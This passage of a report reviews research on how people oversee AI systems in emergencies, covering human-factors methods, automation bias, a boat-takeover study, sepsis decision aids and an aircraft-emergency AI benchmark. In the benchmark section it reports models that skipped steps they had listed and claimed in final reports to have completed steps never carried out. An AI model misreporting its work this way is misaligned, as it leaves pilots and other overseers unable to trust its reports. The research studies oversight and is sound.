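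With a checklist for NRC inspectors, an inspector can evaluate emergency procedures by reviewing them and related documents at a desk, or by walking through them with an operator. Each item addresses one or more kinds of operator error and has a rating for its probable effect on performance, so an inspector with little time can choose the items that matter most. A desk review can find a step that contradicts the one before it, but an inspector probably needs a walk-through to find that the procedure and the switch have different labels, or that two urgent steps are at opposite ends of the room.

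Tests in a full simulator need crews, observers and a working model of the plant, so it makes sense to remove such faults first. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how NRC staff should review the human-factors work of companies applying for permits and licences. In the simulator stage of that work, known as integrated system validation, crews run selected scenarios on the complete design. Before this stage, engineers may draw a timeline of each operator's tasks, with cautious estimates of how long they take based on the written procedures. The simulator runs then test those estimates. A walk-through fits well between the timeline and the simulator runs, because it can show that an operator has to cross the room for a task that looked instant on the timeline.

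OEI's plan for the simulator stage at Nine Mile Point 1, an American reactor, includes questionnaires for the operators, scenarios with their own checklists, and a report on how each discrepancy was resolved. The discrepancy report would be just as useful after a walk-through with an AI assistant. If several pilots miss the cabin heat, somebody has to decide whether to retrain them, change the display or correct the assistant.

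But the nuclear approach doesn't fully transfer. A written procedure stays the same between the walk-through and the simulator unless somebody revises it. An AI assistant that writes new advice each time may leave out a step in one session and include it in the next, so walking through one response provides only limited evidence about the others.

### Supervising a boat from the shore

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, combined thinking aloud with a real takeover. In a sheltered Norwegian harbour, they used a five-metre research vessel that an operator on shore could steer by joystick. Their AI system is meant to keep an autonomous vessel safe between an alert and the operator's takeover. When something unfamiliar appears, an image-interpreting AI model receives one camera image with up to 15 numbered paths drawn on it. Other software has already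 checked that the paths stay on the water. The model picks a path or keeps the vessel where it is, and outputs a brief explanation. The operator can override it at any time.

Five people took part, one at a time. Each first practised driving the boat and thinking aloud. Christensen and colleagues then asked them to imagine that they were responsible for several autonomous ferries and that one had encountered an object it didn't recognise. The researchers didn't tell them that the object was a diver's flag on a blue buoy, which warns that people may be underwater nearby.

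The researchers triggered the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. They brought the participant to the control station only after the boat had started its avoidance manoeuvre. The participant had to work out what was happening, take control and steer to the nearest dock, talking throughout. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked whether the participant had understood the anomaly and the boat's response, and had enough information to take over. The researchers sorted the answers by the three parts of Endsley's definition of situation awareness, with further categories for workload and trust.

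All five identified the anomaly to some extent, took over safely and reached the dock without a collision. Despite this successful outcome, several had not fully understood whether the AI was steering or only making a suggestion, or when it had tried to move away from the flag. An operator who mistakes the AI's steering for a suggestion could leave the boat on a bad course.

The display contributed to the problem. The upper screen showed the alert and the AI's explanation, while the lower one showed the map, the predicted path and the time since detection. Participants who concentrated on the camera picture often missed what was on the map. They found the AI's explanation too long to read while acting, and some ignored it. They asked for the hazard and the boat's path to appear directly on the camera picture.

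Christensen and colleagues treat these findings as guidance for the next prototype, and the evidence supports little more than that. The five participants were an internal sample; three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. The study tested only one scenario, in which the boat's set speed after the alert was one knot. All five participants judged the AI system more useful than no guidance, but the study included no emergency run without it for comparison. The researchers call their method a cognitive walkthrough, but participants did the task themselves, so it was closer to a think-aloud session followed by an interview.

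The study is more seriously limited as evidence about supervision because participants knew from the instructions that they would need to take control. It therefore couldn't show whether they would have decided to intervene on their own. The researchers also didn't deliberately make the AI choose a bad path to see who would object.

Such objections would sometimes have been justified. In a separate test on 40 harbour scenes, some edited to add fires or signs, the best-performing version of the system chose an option that human raters generally found acceptable in 68% of scenes. The AI model used on the boat was also much worse at describing diver's flags than fires. A second AI model gave its descriptions average scores of 0.59 out of 1 for flags and 0.97 for fires. The tests used models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

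### Doctors thinking aloud about sepsis

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had participants who were much more like the people who would really do the supervising. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Doctors treating it often have to decide how much fluid to give, whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors), and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics. Guidelines settle only some of these decisions.

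The researchers first followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then recruited 25 fellows, doctors who had completed their residency and were beginning to make treatment decisions independently. In a video call, each fellow reviewed the same four difficult cases, based on real patients' records, and recommended treatment for the next four hours. The fellows had AI information for all but one of the cases.

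The AI system searched its database for similar patients. Each doctor used three of seven displays. Depending on the display, the doctor might learn what was unusual about the case, how similar patients had fared, what other doctors had done or which treatment the system recommended.

The doctors had to explain their reasoning as if a trainee were shadowing them. If one fell silent, the interviewer asked what they were thinking. Afterwards, at least two researchers coded every transcript, marking each hypothesis, uncertainty and plan, along with any visible influence of the AI information. The researchers grouped the 544 codes and found eleven ways the information affected the doctors' reasoning.

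Mentioning a treatment could make doctors consider it. For a man in his seventies who had been receiving several vasopressors, 12 of the 19 doctors whose AI display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six doctors without AI information considered them. The doctors gave differing accounts of how much the AI had influenced them, so Sivaraman and colleagues could see the pattern only by comparing their reasoning on the same case.

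The result also suggests that if a treatment on the screen is more likely to come to mind, operators supervising an AI's emergency response may be less likely to think of one the AI leaves out. But the study didn't test omissions, and its comparison group had only six doctors.

Information from the AI could also prompt doctors to check more carefully. For a woman in her sixties, one display highlighted a history of heart-valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed no current valve problem. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further evidence and decided that the old problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. The transcripts record what the doctors checked and what they chose, and an examiner would need both to judge their supervision.

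Doctors often disagreed with the AI, but in different ways. Some dismissed its suggestion and went no further. When the AI advised against vasopressors, one doctor suspected that the patient's kidneys were failing because of liver disease and argued that she needed a higher blood pressure. Another was surprised that the AI favoured stopping both fluids and vasopressors, then thought of a sedative that could explain the low pressure. That doctor still gave some fluid, but planned to stop treatment if the patient improved. A tally of accepted and rejected recommendations would leave out these reasons, and an examiner needs them to judge whether an objection was well reasoned or only happened to be right.

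The study doesn't establish how well doctors catch bad advice. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't plant any faults or measure whether the AI information improved decisions, and several treatments could be defensible for the same patient. They also told the doctors that expert clinicians had validated the system and that it was generally accurate, which may have made the doctors trust it more. When doctors wanted more information, the interviewer asked what they would recommend without it. This kept the cases comparable but removed one of the most natural ways to check an AI's advice. Sepsis can be an emergency, but the doctors were preparing for a discussion on morning rounds, not treating a deteriorating patient.

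### Objections and possible remedies

A walk-through puts the operator under little or no time pressure. The pilot in the parked Cessna can spend 30 seconds on a decision that a real fire might allow two seconds for. Examiners can partly make up for this by timing each answer. If the pilot takes 30 seconds to notice the missing step, they have found a problem even though the answer was right. Examiners could also run the scenario once at full speed without questions, then go through it slowly with a different pilot. Even so, measuring a takeover requires a simulator or a live trial.

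Prompting is harder to avoid, because anything the examiner says can give something away, as Au's word "surging" did. If the examiner asks "What would you check?" only when the cabin-heat step is missing, the pilot can tell from the question that something is wrong. Asking the same questions at every decision point, including those where nothing is wrong, makes this clue much weaker, but a pilot who has heard that question five times will probably still check more than usual. Examiners should therefore give most weight to what the operator says before being asked anything.

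Talking may also change the task. It takes some attention, which matters more for a pilot flying a glide than for a doctor reading a record. It could also improve performance. The sepsis doctors had to explain themselves to an imaginary trainee, which may have led them to look for reasons they wouldn't have sought otherwise. Neither study included a group that worked in silence, so we can't tell how large these effects were. An examiner could find out by having half the operators do the same scenario without speaking, then comparing the two groups' actions and times.

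Operators may also stop talking when they are busiest. A pilot who goes quiet during the glide may be monitoring the airspeed closely or may have forgotten it, and the examiner can't tell which from the recording. The examiner can ask afterwards to avoid interrupting the pilot, but the answer then depends on the pilot's memory.

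## Interviews with the people who would supervise

Interviewers can ask operators about emergencies they have handled, rather than ones an examiner made up for a walk-through, and about the conditions in which they would supervise an AI system. Those conditions can matter as much as skill. For example, a nurse may notice that a machine is giving too much of a drug but be unable to stop it because only a doctor in another room is allowed to.

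In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer puts the same main questions to everyone but follows up freely on the answers. A fixed questionnaire is easier to compare across people, but it can't pursue a surprising remark. An interviewer could ask someone who would supervise an AI system's emergency response:

- When did you last think that a device or a colleague was doing the wrong thing in an emergency? How could you tell, and what did you do?
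- If the system began a response you disagreed with, who could stop it? Would you need anyone's permission?
- What would you look at first to see whether the response was working?
- What else would you be doing at that moment?
- What would happen to you if you overrode the system and the patient died? What if you had left it alone?

Questions about particular events are usually better than questions about habits. Almost anyone will say yes to "Do you check the system's recommendations?", but someone who has never caught a wrong recommendation will find it harder to answer "What was the last wrong recommendation you caught?"

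The interviewer needs to find out whether the person is thinking of using a device or supervising a system. A surgeon who says "I'm always in control" may be thinking of today's directly controlled robots and may never have thought about supervising one that moves by itself.

### Going back through a real incident

Experts often can't explain how they recognise trouble, and they tend to answer general questions in general terms. The critical decision method is meant to address both problems. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s, partly through research with experienced fire commanders. The interviewer picks one difficult incident that the expert handled and goes through it with them, usually in four passes.

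Suppose a pilot once saw the oil pressure fall in flight and landed at the nearest airfield.

1. **The story.** The pilot tells it from beginning to end with few interruptions. The interviewer makes sure that the pilot's own decisions affected what happened.
2. **The timeline.** They put the events in order and mark the points where the pilot's understanding changed. "The pressure dropped and I diverted" may turn out to cover four minutes in which the pilot blamed the gauge.
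3. **The detail.** At each of those points, the interviewer asks what the pilot saw, heard and smelled, what they expected next, and which other actions they considered. The pilot may remember that the engine sounded different before the temperature needle moved.
4. **The what-ifs.** The interviewer changes the facts. What would a newly qualified pilot have missed? What if an AI assistant had insisted that the gauge was faulty?

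The third pass is the most useful for designing oversight. If pilots rely on the sound of the engine, a supervisor watching from the ground will not have that cue unless the designers transmit the sound. Designers might never learn of this cue from a checklist or a list of instruments.

The method depends on experts remembering incidents in some detail. O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Remembrance of cases past*, surveyed 1,081 pilots online, and more than half could give details of an earlier case they had drawn on during a critical event in flight. This is encouraging, but the survey relied on the pilots' own accounts of what guided them.

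Few people have supervised an AI system through an emergency, so the first three passes of the interview will mostly cover emergencies that operators handled themselves or with ordinary automation. Only the what-if questions will be about AI. The answers to those are predictions, and an analyst should keep them separate from the operators' memories.

### Coding the transcripts

Researchers code interview transcripts much as they code walk-throughs, then group the codes into themes. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) did this with interviews of 25 American emergency medical clinicians. Two researchers first coded independently and agreed on a shared list of codes. Some codes, such as "AI trust", came from the interview guide and earlier research, and others from what the clinicians said. The two researchers compared their work on a random fifth of the transcripts,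 settled their disagreements, then each coded the whole set.

To measure how well they agreed, they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 remarks and mark those in which a pilot describes checking an instrument. Each marks 20 remarks, and 15 of these are the same. Both leave the same 75 unmarked, so they agree on 90%. If each had marked 20% at random, they would still have agreed on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

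Hou and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.89, which is high. The score shows that the two coders applied the codes in much the same way, but it doesn't measure whether the clinicians' accounts were accurate. Two coders can agree that a pilot described checking the oil temperature even if the pilot never looked at it. Some qualitative researchers reject such scores altogether because they see coding as interpretation, on which careful readers may reasonably differ.

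### Ambulance crews on protocol and instinct

The clinicians in that study work on ambulances and treat patients under detailed protocols. Twelve were basic emergency medical technicians (EMTs), four were advanced EMTs and nine were paramedics. The interviews took place in June and July 2025 and lasted 22 to 63 minutes.

Nine of the 25 interviewees challenged the idea that people rise to the occasion in a crisis. One EMT said "we all fall to the level of our training" and warned that people who go by instinct can make mistakes. When things go wrong, these clinicians return to the basics and follow the protocol.

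This partly helps supervision, because a crew that knows its protocol can compare an AI system's advice with it. But one clinician described getting tunnel vision under pressure and missing other things. A crew member absorbed in the next step of the protocol may not look at the AI's advice, or may not notice that the patient no longer fits the protocol.

The clinicians' preference for protocol also seems to conflict with earlier research, cited by Hou and colleagues, in which paramedics shifted from analytical to intuitive thinking during emergencies. Both could be true, since a paramedic may recognise a cardiac arrest by intuition and then treat it by protocol, and a well-practised protocol may take little deliberate thought. Experience may also matter, as the basic EMTs had worked in the field for an average of only 2.4 years and so had less of the instinct that comes with practice.

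The interviews are more informative about working conditions. Nineteen of the 25 interviewees said that information gets distorted as it passes from caller to dispatcher to crew. One EMT had arrived at several calls for abdominal pain and found patients in full cardiac arrest. An AI system working from the dispatcher's notes could prepare a response to the wrong emergency. Crews already expect the notes to be wrong and assess each patient themselves, and a supervisor of such a system would need to do the same.

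They also described how crews deal with disagreement. In one case, a clinician at a remote scene wanted to call a helicopter, but a paramedic still on the way refused. The two could communicate only through a third person. The clinician could see the patient but could not get the decision changed. A clinician supervising an AI system could be in the same position if someone else had the authority to override it.

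The same clinician said that when a partner's attitude changes, you go along with it and work out the reasons later. That may be sensible when two people have the same training and no time to argue. If crews treated an AI system as a partner in this sense, they would follow it without checking.

### Specialists on authority and responsibility

For *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026) asked ten specialists about a robot that exists only as a design. The specialists were three gynaecologists, two anaesthetists, two women's health nurses and three engineers. The robot would travel through the womb to remove polyps or block the fallopian tubes. These are not emergency operations, but complications could turn them into emergencies.

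Participants from every profession said that a physician would need to keep overseeing the robot. One gynaecologist wanted supervision to stay active throughout because of unexpected complications, and another said that the robot should never make critical clinical decisions without a physician's approval. A third expected it to be hard to determine who was responsible for a complication. The engineers emphasised sensors, navigation and safety algorithms more.

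However, the design that the researchers presented before the interviews already included supervision by a physician, who watches throughout, approves every irreversible action, and can pause, redirect, abort or retrieve the robot. The participants may well have believed in supervision anyway, but their support for it is weaker evidence than if they had suggested it unprompted.

None of the six main questions covered how a physician would recognise that the robot was heading for the wrong place, or how much time they would have to stop it. The design calls for an immediate interruption after an unexpected finding or a malfunction, but this helps only if the robot or the physician detects the problem. The specialists said who should be in charge, but their answers don't show that anyone could supervise the robot effectively.

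The researchers interviewed only a few people, for about 20 minutes each on average. They did not record the interviews, and reconstructed the quotations from written notes. They also give two different specialties for the same engineer. With so few interviews and such limited records, the study is more useful for finding questions than for settling them. One question is who would be responsible for a complication, which a hospital would have to answer before using such a robot.

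For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) conducted 40 interviews between 2019 and 2021 with 35 people in England who shape the rules and organisations around healthcare AI. Seventeen worked in regulation or national governance, seven for technology companies, and nine for healthcare organisations, six of them as clinicians. The other two were a human-factors specialist and a patient representative. Macrae chose people with practical experience of AI in healthcare to avoid speculation.

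His questions included how AI would change the way people work and what should happen if an AI system were implicated in a patient safety event. These questions help establish who would investigate a failure or withdraw a faulty system. With only six clinicians in the sample, the interviews are less useful for learning what a supervisor would notice at the bedside. Many of the interviews also referred to software that interprets medical images, which seldom has to respond to an emergency within seconds.

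Macrae began coding the interviews with a template of five sources of risk (structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural) from his earlier analysis of the fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018. One pattern in the template, "invisible automation", covers weak arrangements for keeping people aware of what an automated system is doing. The template makes it easier to compare healthcare with transport, but it can lead analysts to focus on the problems it already names. Macrae tried to limit this by adding to the template as he worked through the interviews.

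### Fire indications that weren't there

An interview about a past emergency depends on the operator's memory of it. After a simulated emergency, researchers can compare the operator's memory with what the instruments showed.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), had airline-type flights flown by pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are mostly electronic displays.

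The pilots used ordinary automation, not AI. The scenarios gave them chances to make omission errors, where a pilot misses a problem because the automation doesn't announce it, and commission errors, where a pilot follows a wrong message without checking it or despite evidence against it.

One of the events was a false engine fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that pilots shut down the engine and afterwards justified this by citing several confirming indications, none of which had been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory". She doesn't report how many pilots shut down the engine or misremembered the cues, so her account can't show how common the error is.

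The pilots' explanations would have sounded convincing in an interview. An interviewer using the critical decision method might have recorded the imagined indications as expert cues and recommended them for training. Mosier suggests that experience can contribute to the error, because experienced pilots may see what they expect to see. A pilot who knows which indications usually accompany an engine fire knows enough to imagine the missing ones.

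The pilots' accounts also don't establish what went wrong at the time. A pilot might never have looked at the other instruments, might have dismissed their readings, or might have looked without taking them in. Each problem would need a different remedy. Eye tracking could help identify the pilots who never looked, but it would be less useful for telling the other two problems apart.

Mosier reports the same false memories in a 2001 study of air crews. That makes it less likely that the first result was a one-off, but she and Skitka worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication.

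Some of what the pilots said about themselves matched their conduct. Those who said they felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability experimentally, it made no significant difference. Feeling accountable may lead pilots to check, or careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. In either case, an organisation probably can't produce the same result just by telling operators that they are accountable.

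### Doubting a machine and following it anyway

People can also describe their attitude to a machine accurately and still act against that attitude. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

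Afterwards, the students with the aid estimated that about 82% of its instructions had been correct. The true figure was 94%, so they underestimated it, and nearly all of them could honestly have told an interviewer that they didn't trust it completely. But they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

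Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Relying on the aid was reasonable overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and the others to about 84. But the students with the aid often failed to use better information on the same screen.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways to make people check. Telling them they must verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display or having a second person help monitor. Explaining the two kinds of error did help, but those students still followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training.

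These rates come from students pressing buttons for course credit, so they don't carry over to pilots in danger. But the experiment does weaken a common kind of interview evidence, in which an operator says "I know I have to verify what it tells me." This shows that the operator has understood the instruction, but students who received that instruction did little better than the others.

Time pressure can widen the gap between what people say they do and what they actually do. Mosier describes an analysis of incident reports in which pilots dealing with equipment problems tended to report checking and cross-checking their instruments. In a later experiment, pilots under time pressure searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. A pilot who describes careful cross-checking in an interview may be accurately describing what they do when they have time.

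The ambulance clinicians' accounts of falling back on training are better supported. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress kept up their well-rehearsed checklist actions, while their communication and overall performance got worse. The paramedics' recall of the case also got worse, which is a problem for the critical decision method because it depends on people's memories of stressful incidents.

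### What to ask, and what to observe

Operators are often the best source on who may override a system, who they think would be blamed, and what other jobs they would be doing at the time. Interviewers should still compare their answers with the written rules. Mistaken beliefs are useful findings too, because they could delay an intervention as much as a real restriction. For example, a nurse might believe that only a doctor may stop the machine when the hospital's policy also allows nurses to stop it.

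Cues that experts report need a different kind of check, in a simulator. When several experts independently mention the sound of the engine, researchers have good reason to include it. They can then remove or change the sound and see whether the pilots' decisions change. Until they have tested it, the cue is only a plausible explanation of how the experts recognised the problem.

Researchers can use interviews to find out where what people say differs from what they do, but not to measure how often or how quickly operators would catch a wrong response. Confidence is a poor substitute for those measurements, since an operator can feel in control without being able to correct the system. Researchers could ask the Cessna pilot what evidence, besides the tablet's message, would justify shutting down the engine. Some weeks later, they could put the pilot in a simulator with a false fire message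 and no smoke, then ask what the pilot had seen. The pilot might say in the first interview that they would want to see smoke, shut down the only engine without seeing any, and afterwards remember smoke. Both interviews would then sound reasonable, even though the pilot had made an unnecessary forced landing.

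## Checking what a system says it will do in an emergency

Ideally, researchers would assess the same operators on one AI system's emergency responses using a recall test, a walk-through and an interview, then see which result best predicted who caught the system's faults. Searches of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed and the wider web found no study that did this.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), twenty experienced primary-care physicians reviewed consultations without knowing whether an AI system or a clinician had conducted them. They edited the proposed message to the patient and decided whether to send it, under instructions to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. The researchers later interviewed seven of them. However, the consultations were not emergencies, and the study apparently included no recall test.

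Anyone assessing how well operators can check a system's stated behaviour therefore has to combine evidence from AI systems handling simulated emergencies unsupervised with evidence from people supervising AI in non-emergency work.

### Correctness, completeness and follow-through

In the engine-fire example, the assistant lists five steps, leaves out the cabin heat and gives 85 knots instead of 100. The pilot has three things to check:

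- **Correctness:** is each stated step right?
- **Completeness:** is anything missing?
- **Follow-through:** will the assistant do in a real fire what it says now?

Knowing the procedure mostly helps the pilot check whether the listed steps are correct, because each line on the tablet prompts their memory. The pilot can recognise 85 knots as wrong even after forgetting half the other steps.

Nothing on the tablet prompts the pilot to think of the cabin heat. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI-assisted legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. That is a little too pessimistic for the Cessna, because the handbook contains the finished work, but a pilot without the handbook has to redo it from memory.

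Suppose the pilot has also forgotten the cabin heat. The pilot corrects the airspeed, compares the assistant's five steps with the five they remember, and finds that they match. This will probably make the pilot more confident, since two apparently separate sources agree, but they agree because both leave out the cabin heat.

How often the pilot and the assistant both miss the same step depends on whether their lapses are related. If the pilot forgets to shut off the cabin heat one time in five, the assistant omits it one time in ten, and the lapses are independent, both will miss it one time in 50. But the lapses may well be related. Shutting off the heater does nothing to put out the fire, so both may easily overlook it, and a pilot who studies with the assistant could learn its omissions. In the worst case, the pilot forgets the step every time the assistant omits it, so the omission goes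 unnoticed one time in ten.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgments in science, has people establish the answer independently and keep a verified reference. A pilot could do the same by writing down the steps before looking at the tablet, so that the assistant's list can't influence their own. But a pilot who has forgotten the cabin heat will still leave it out, and would discover the omission only by checking the handbook.

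Some emergencies have no agreed procedure against which to check an AI system's plan. In robotic surgery, the team may have to detach the robot from the patient quickly because of heavy bleeding or a cardiac arrest. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) reports that no standard protocol for this is in wide use. A surgeon could still object to a step in an AI system's plan, but would have no accepted list of steps to show that the plan was incomplete.

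Knowing the procedure hardly helps a pilot predict whether the assistant will follow it. If two copies of the assistant display the same six correct steps, but one will skip the cabin heat step in a real fire, even a pilot who knows the handbook by heart could only guess which copy is faulty.

| What the pilot has | Wrong airspeed on the list | Cabin heat missing from the list | Correct list, but the assistant skips a step in the fire |
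|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps in memory | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can't tell from the list |
| Five steps in memory, without the cabin heat | Can catch it | Will probably miss it | Can't tell from the list |
| The handbook open | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can't tell from the list |

To check whether the assistant will do what it says, the pilot needs evidence about the assistant itself, such as simulator runs with the same software version. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents involving deployed AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) and finds failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed. It also finds that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the underlying model. A model that is easy to check in one cockpit could therefore be nearly impossible to check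 in another.

### Are omissions really harder to catch?

AI reviewers are clearly worse at finding omissions than at finding errors in what is written. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), AI models reviewed answer keys for a language task from which researchers had removed some correct entries and to which they had added some wrong ones. The models caught 71–86% of the added entries but only 10–15% of the removed ones. The size of the gap varied with how much help the models had, but they always did worse on omissions.

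Unlike LLM judges, people may notice omissions about as often as factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted faults of both kinds. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of each, so they missed most of the omissions and most of the errors.

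One experiment on patient messages doesn't show that pilots would notice a missing step as readily as a wrong number. Much may depend on what reviewers are looking for. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, points out that looking for what is missing is different from reading what is there. Physicians who know what a patient message should contain may look for omissions without being told to, while a pilot with a tidy five-step list may not.

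The evidence is stronger against using a second AI system to check the first one's list for gaps, at least if the second system doesn't have the handbook. People can't be relied on to catch everything either. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real deployment of medical AI in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

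### The faults AI agents make in aircraft emergencies

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of which faults a pilot might have to catch. It tested 12 AI models on 73 simulated emergency tasks in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper Seminole. The AI model read the instruments and set the switches by issuing software commands, while a captain who existed only in the instructions flew the aircraft. No real person supervised the model.

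The models had no access to the handbooks' emergency procedures, so they had to recall them. A model succeeded only if it reached every goal the researchers had taken from the handbook and broke none of their safety rules. A violation still counted if the model later put the switch back. Each model attempted each task three times.

The most successful model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, and the least successful in 12.3%. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model met every requirement the researchers had marked as critical but missed at least one other. A pilot could easily overlook such failures, because the main problem appears to be over. They occurred even though the researchers had warned the models that normal readings didn't mean the procedure was complete.

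Yuan and colleagues also examined all 557 failed runs by four models whose reasoning they could read. In 39.1% of these runs, the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook. Many of the reasons would be sensible general advice. When an engine catches fire in the Piper, the handbook calls for opening the cowl flap, which lets air out of the engine compartment. Three of the four models closed it in some runs, reasoning that less air would starve the fire. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, all four sometimes opened the cabin vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on. The handbook requires the crew to confirm that the fire is out first.

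A pilot could find these explanations convincing for the same reason that the models produced them. Starving a fire of air is usually sensible, so a pilot who knows about fires in general but doesn't know this handbook might approve the closed cowl flap. Some of the airline pilots in Au's experiment added steps to their checklists because they misunderstood how the aircraft worked, so people can make this kind of mistake without AI.

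Results on one aircraft can also be a poor guide to another. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all six engine-fire runs in the Cessna but in only one of 12 in the Piper. Cessna pilots who judged it only on their own aircraft would think it excellent at handling engine fires.

This problem may shrink more slowly than others as models become more capable. Yuan and colleagues chose 20 tasks from the emergencies in which at least three of the four models had given the same mistaken reason. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on these tasks, compared with 80% on other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. The more successful of the four models generally had far fewer failures without a stated reason, but about as many failures with one. If that pattern holds, better assistants will make fewer careless slips, and a larger share of their remaining failures will come with a plausible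 explanation. Four models are too few to be confident about that.

The benchmark was artificially hard in one way, because a real assistant could have the handbook stored on the tablet and would then probably omit fewer steps. The Cessna engine-fire result also comes from only two tasks, and newer models may do better overall.

### Why one correct answer is weak evidence

Inconsistency was the most common problem in the 557 failed runs, affecting 54.4% of them. The model typically left out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues recorded 25 steps that it omitted, and it had performed 88% of them in another run of the identical task. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain those omissions, so a pilot who saw the model perform a step once would learn little about whether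 it would do so next time.

In other runs, the models' actions did not match their plans or final reports. Some models listed a step and then skipped it without explanation, or claimed at the end to have completed a step they had never carried out. A pilot who approved the list, or relied on the assistant's final report, would have missed these faults. A written exam is not a sufficient check either. Six of the models answered between 74% and 89% of 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions correctly, but they succeeded in only 12% to 59% of their runs.

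Repeating the emergency in a simulator gives better evidence. Suppose the assistant skips the cabin heat in one run out of five, at random. A single run will look fine 80% of the time. The chance of seeing the omission at least once is about 49% over three runs (1 − 0.8³) and about 89% over ten. The pilot has to check what the assistant did in each run, because asking it for its list ten times would test only whether its statements are consistent.

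The pilot also needs to check again after correcting a fault. Chen and colleagues gave AI systems the evidence from 300 medical cases in the order it became available, and the systems recommended tests and treatment at each stage. When a system made its first error, it received either a simple instruction to reconsider or a correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reason. Across 150 errors that physicians had rated, the explained corrections fixed 73.6%, compared with 24.8% for the simple instruction.

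Procedural knowledge also helps a pilot correct the assistant. A pilot who knows the procedure can tell it to add the cabin heat, while one who only senses that the list is wrong can just tell it to try again. But Chen and colleagues also found that a new, potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. A pilot who has the cabin heat added and then checks only that line could miss a change elsewhere. The experiment tested how the systems responded to corrections, not whether a clinician would have spotted the errors.

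### Thirty-six people overseeing a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check an AI agent's software work and where their checking fails. Nobody in the study was in danger, and the participants could take their time. They could also run the agent's code to see what it did, whereas a pilot can't start an engine fire to test how an assistant would respond.

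The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they had accepted an AI system's output without evaluating it properly and realised this only later. The main experiment had 36 participants, who completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a defect but passed the check. The participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

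The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running a test.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find the defect and fix it.

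Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Their confidence gave little warning when the defect remained. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat better, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. But a person who habitually gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more thorough than one who gave low ratings. An airline that asked its pilots how carefully they had checked an assistant could therefore learn something from a change in one pilot's answers, but not much from ranking pilots by their answers.

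Nor was visible activity enough. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the automatic check. The researchers traced how far it got:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any additional checking | 65 |
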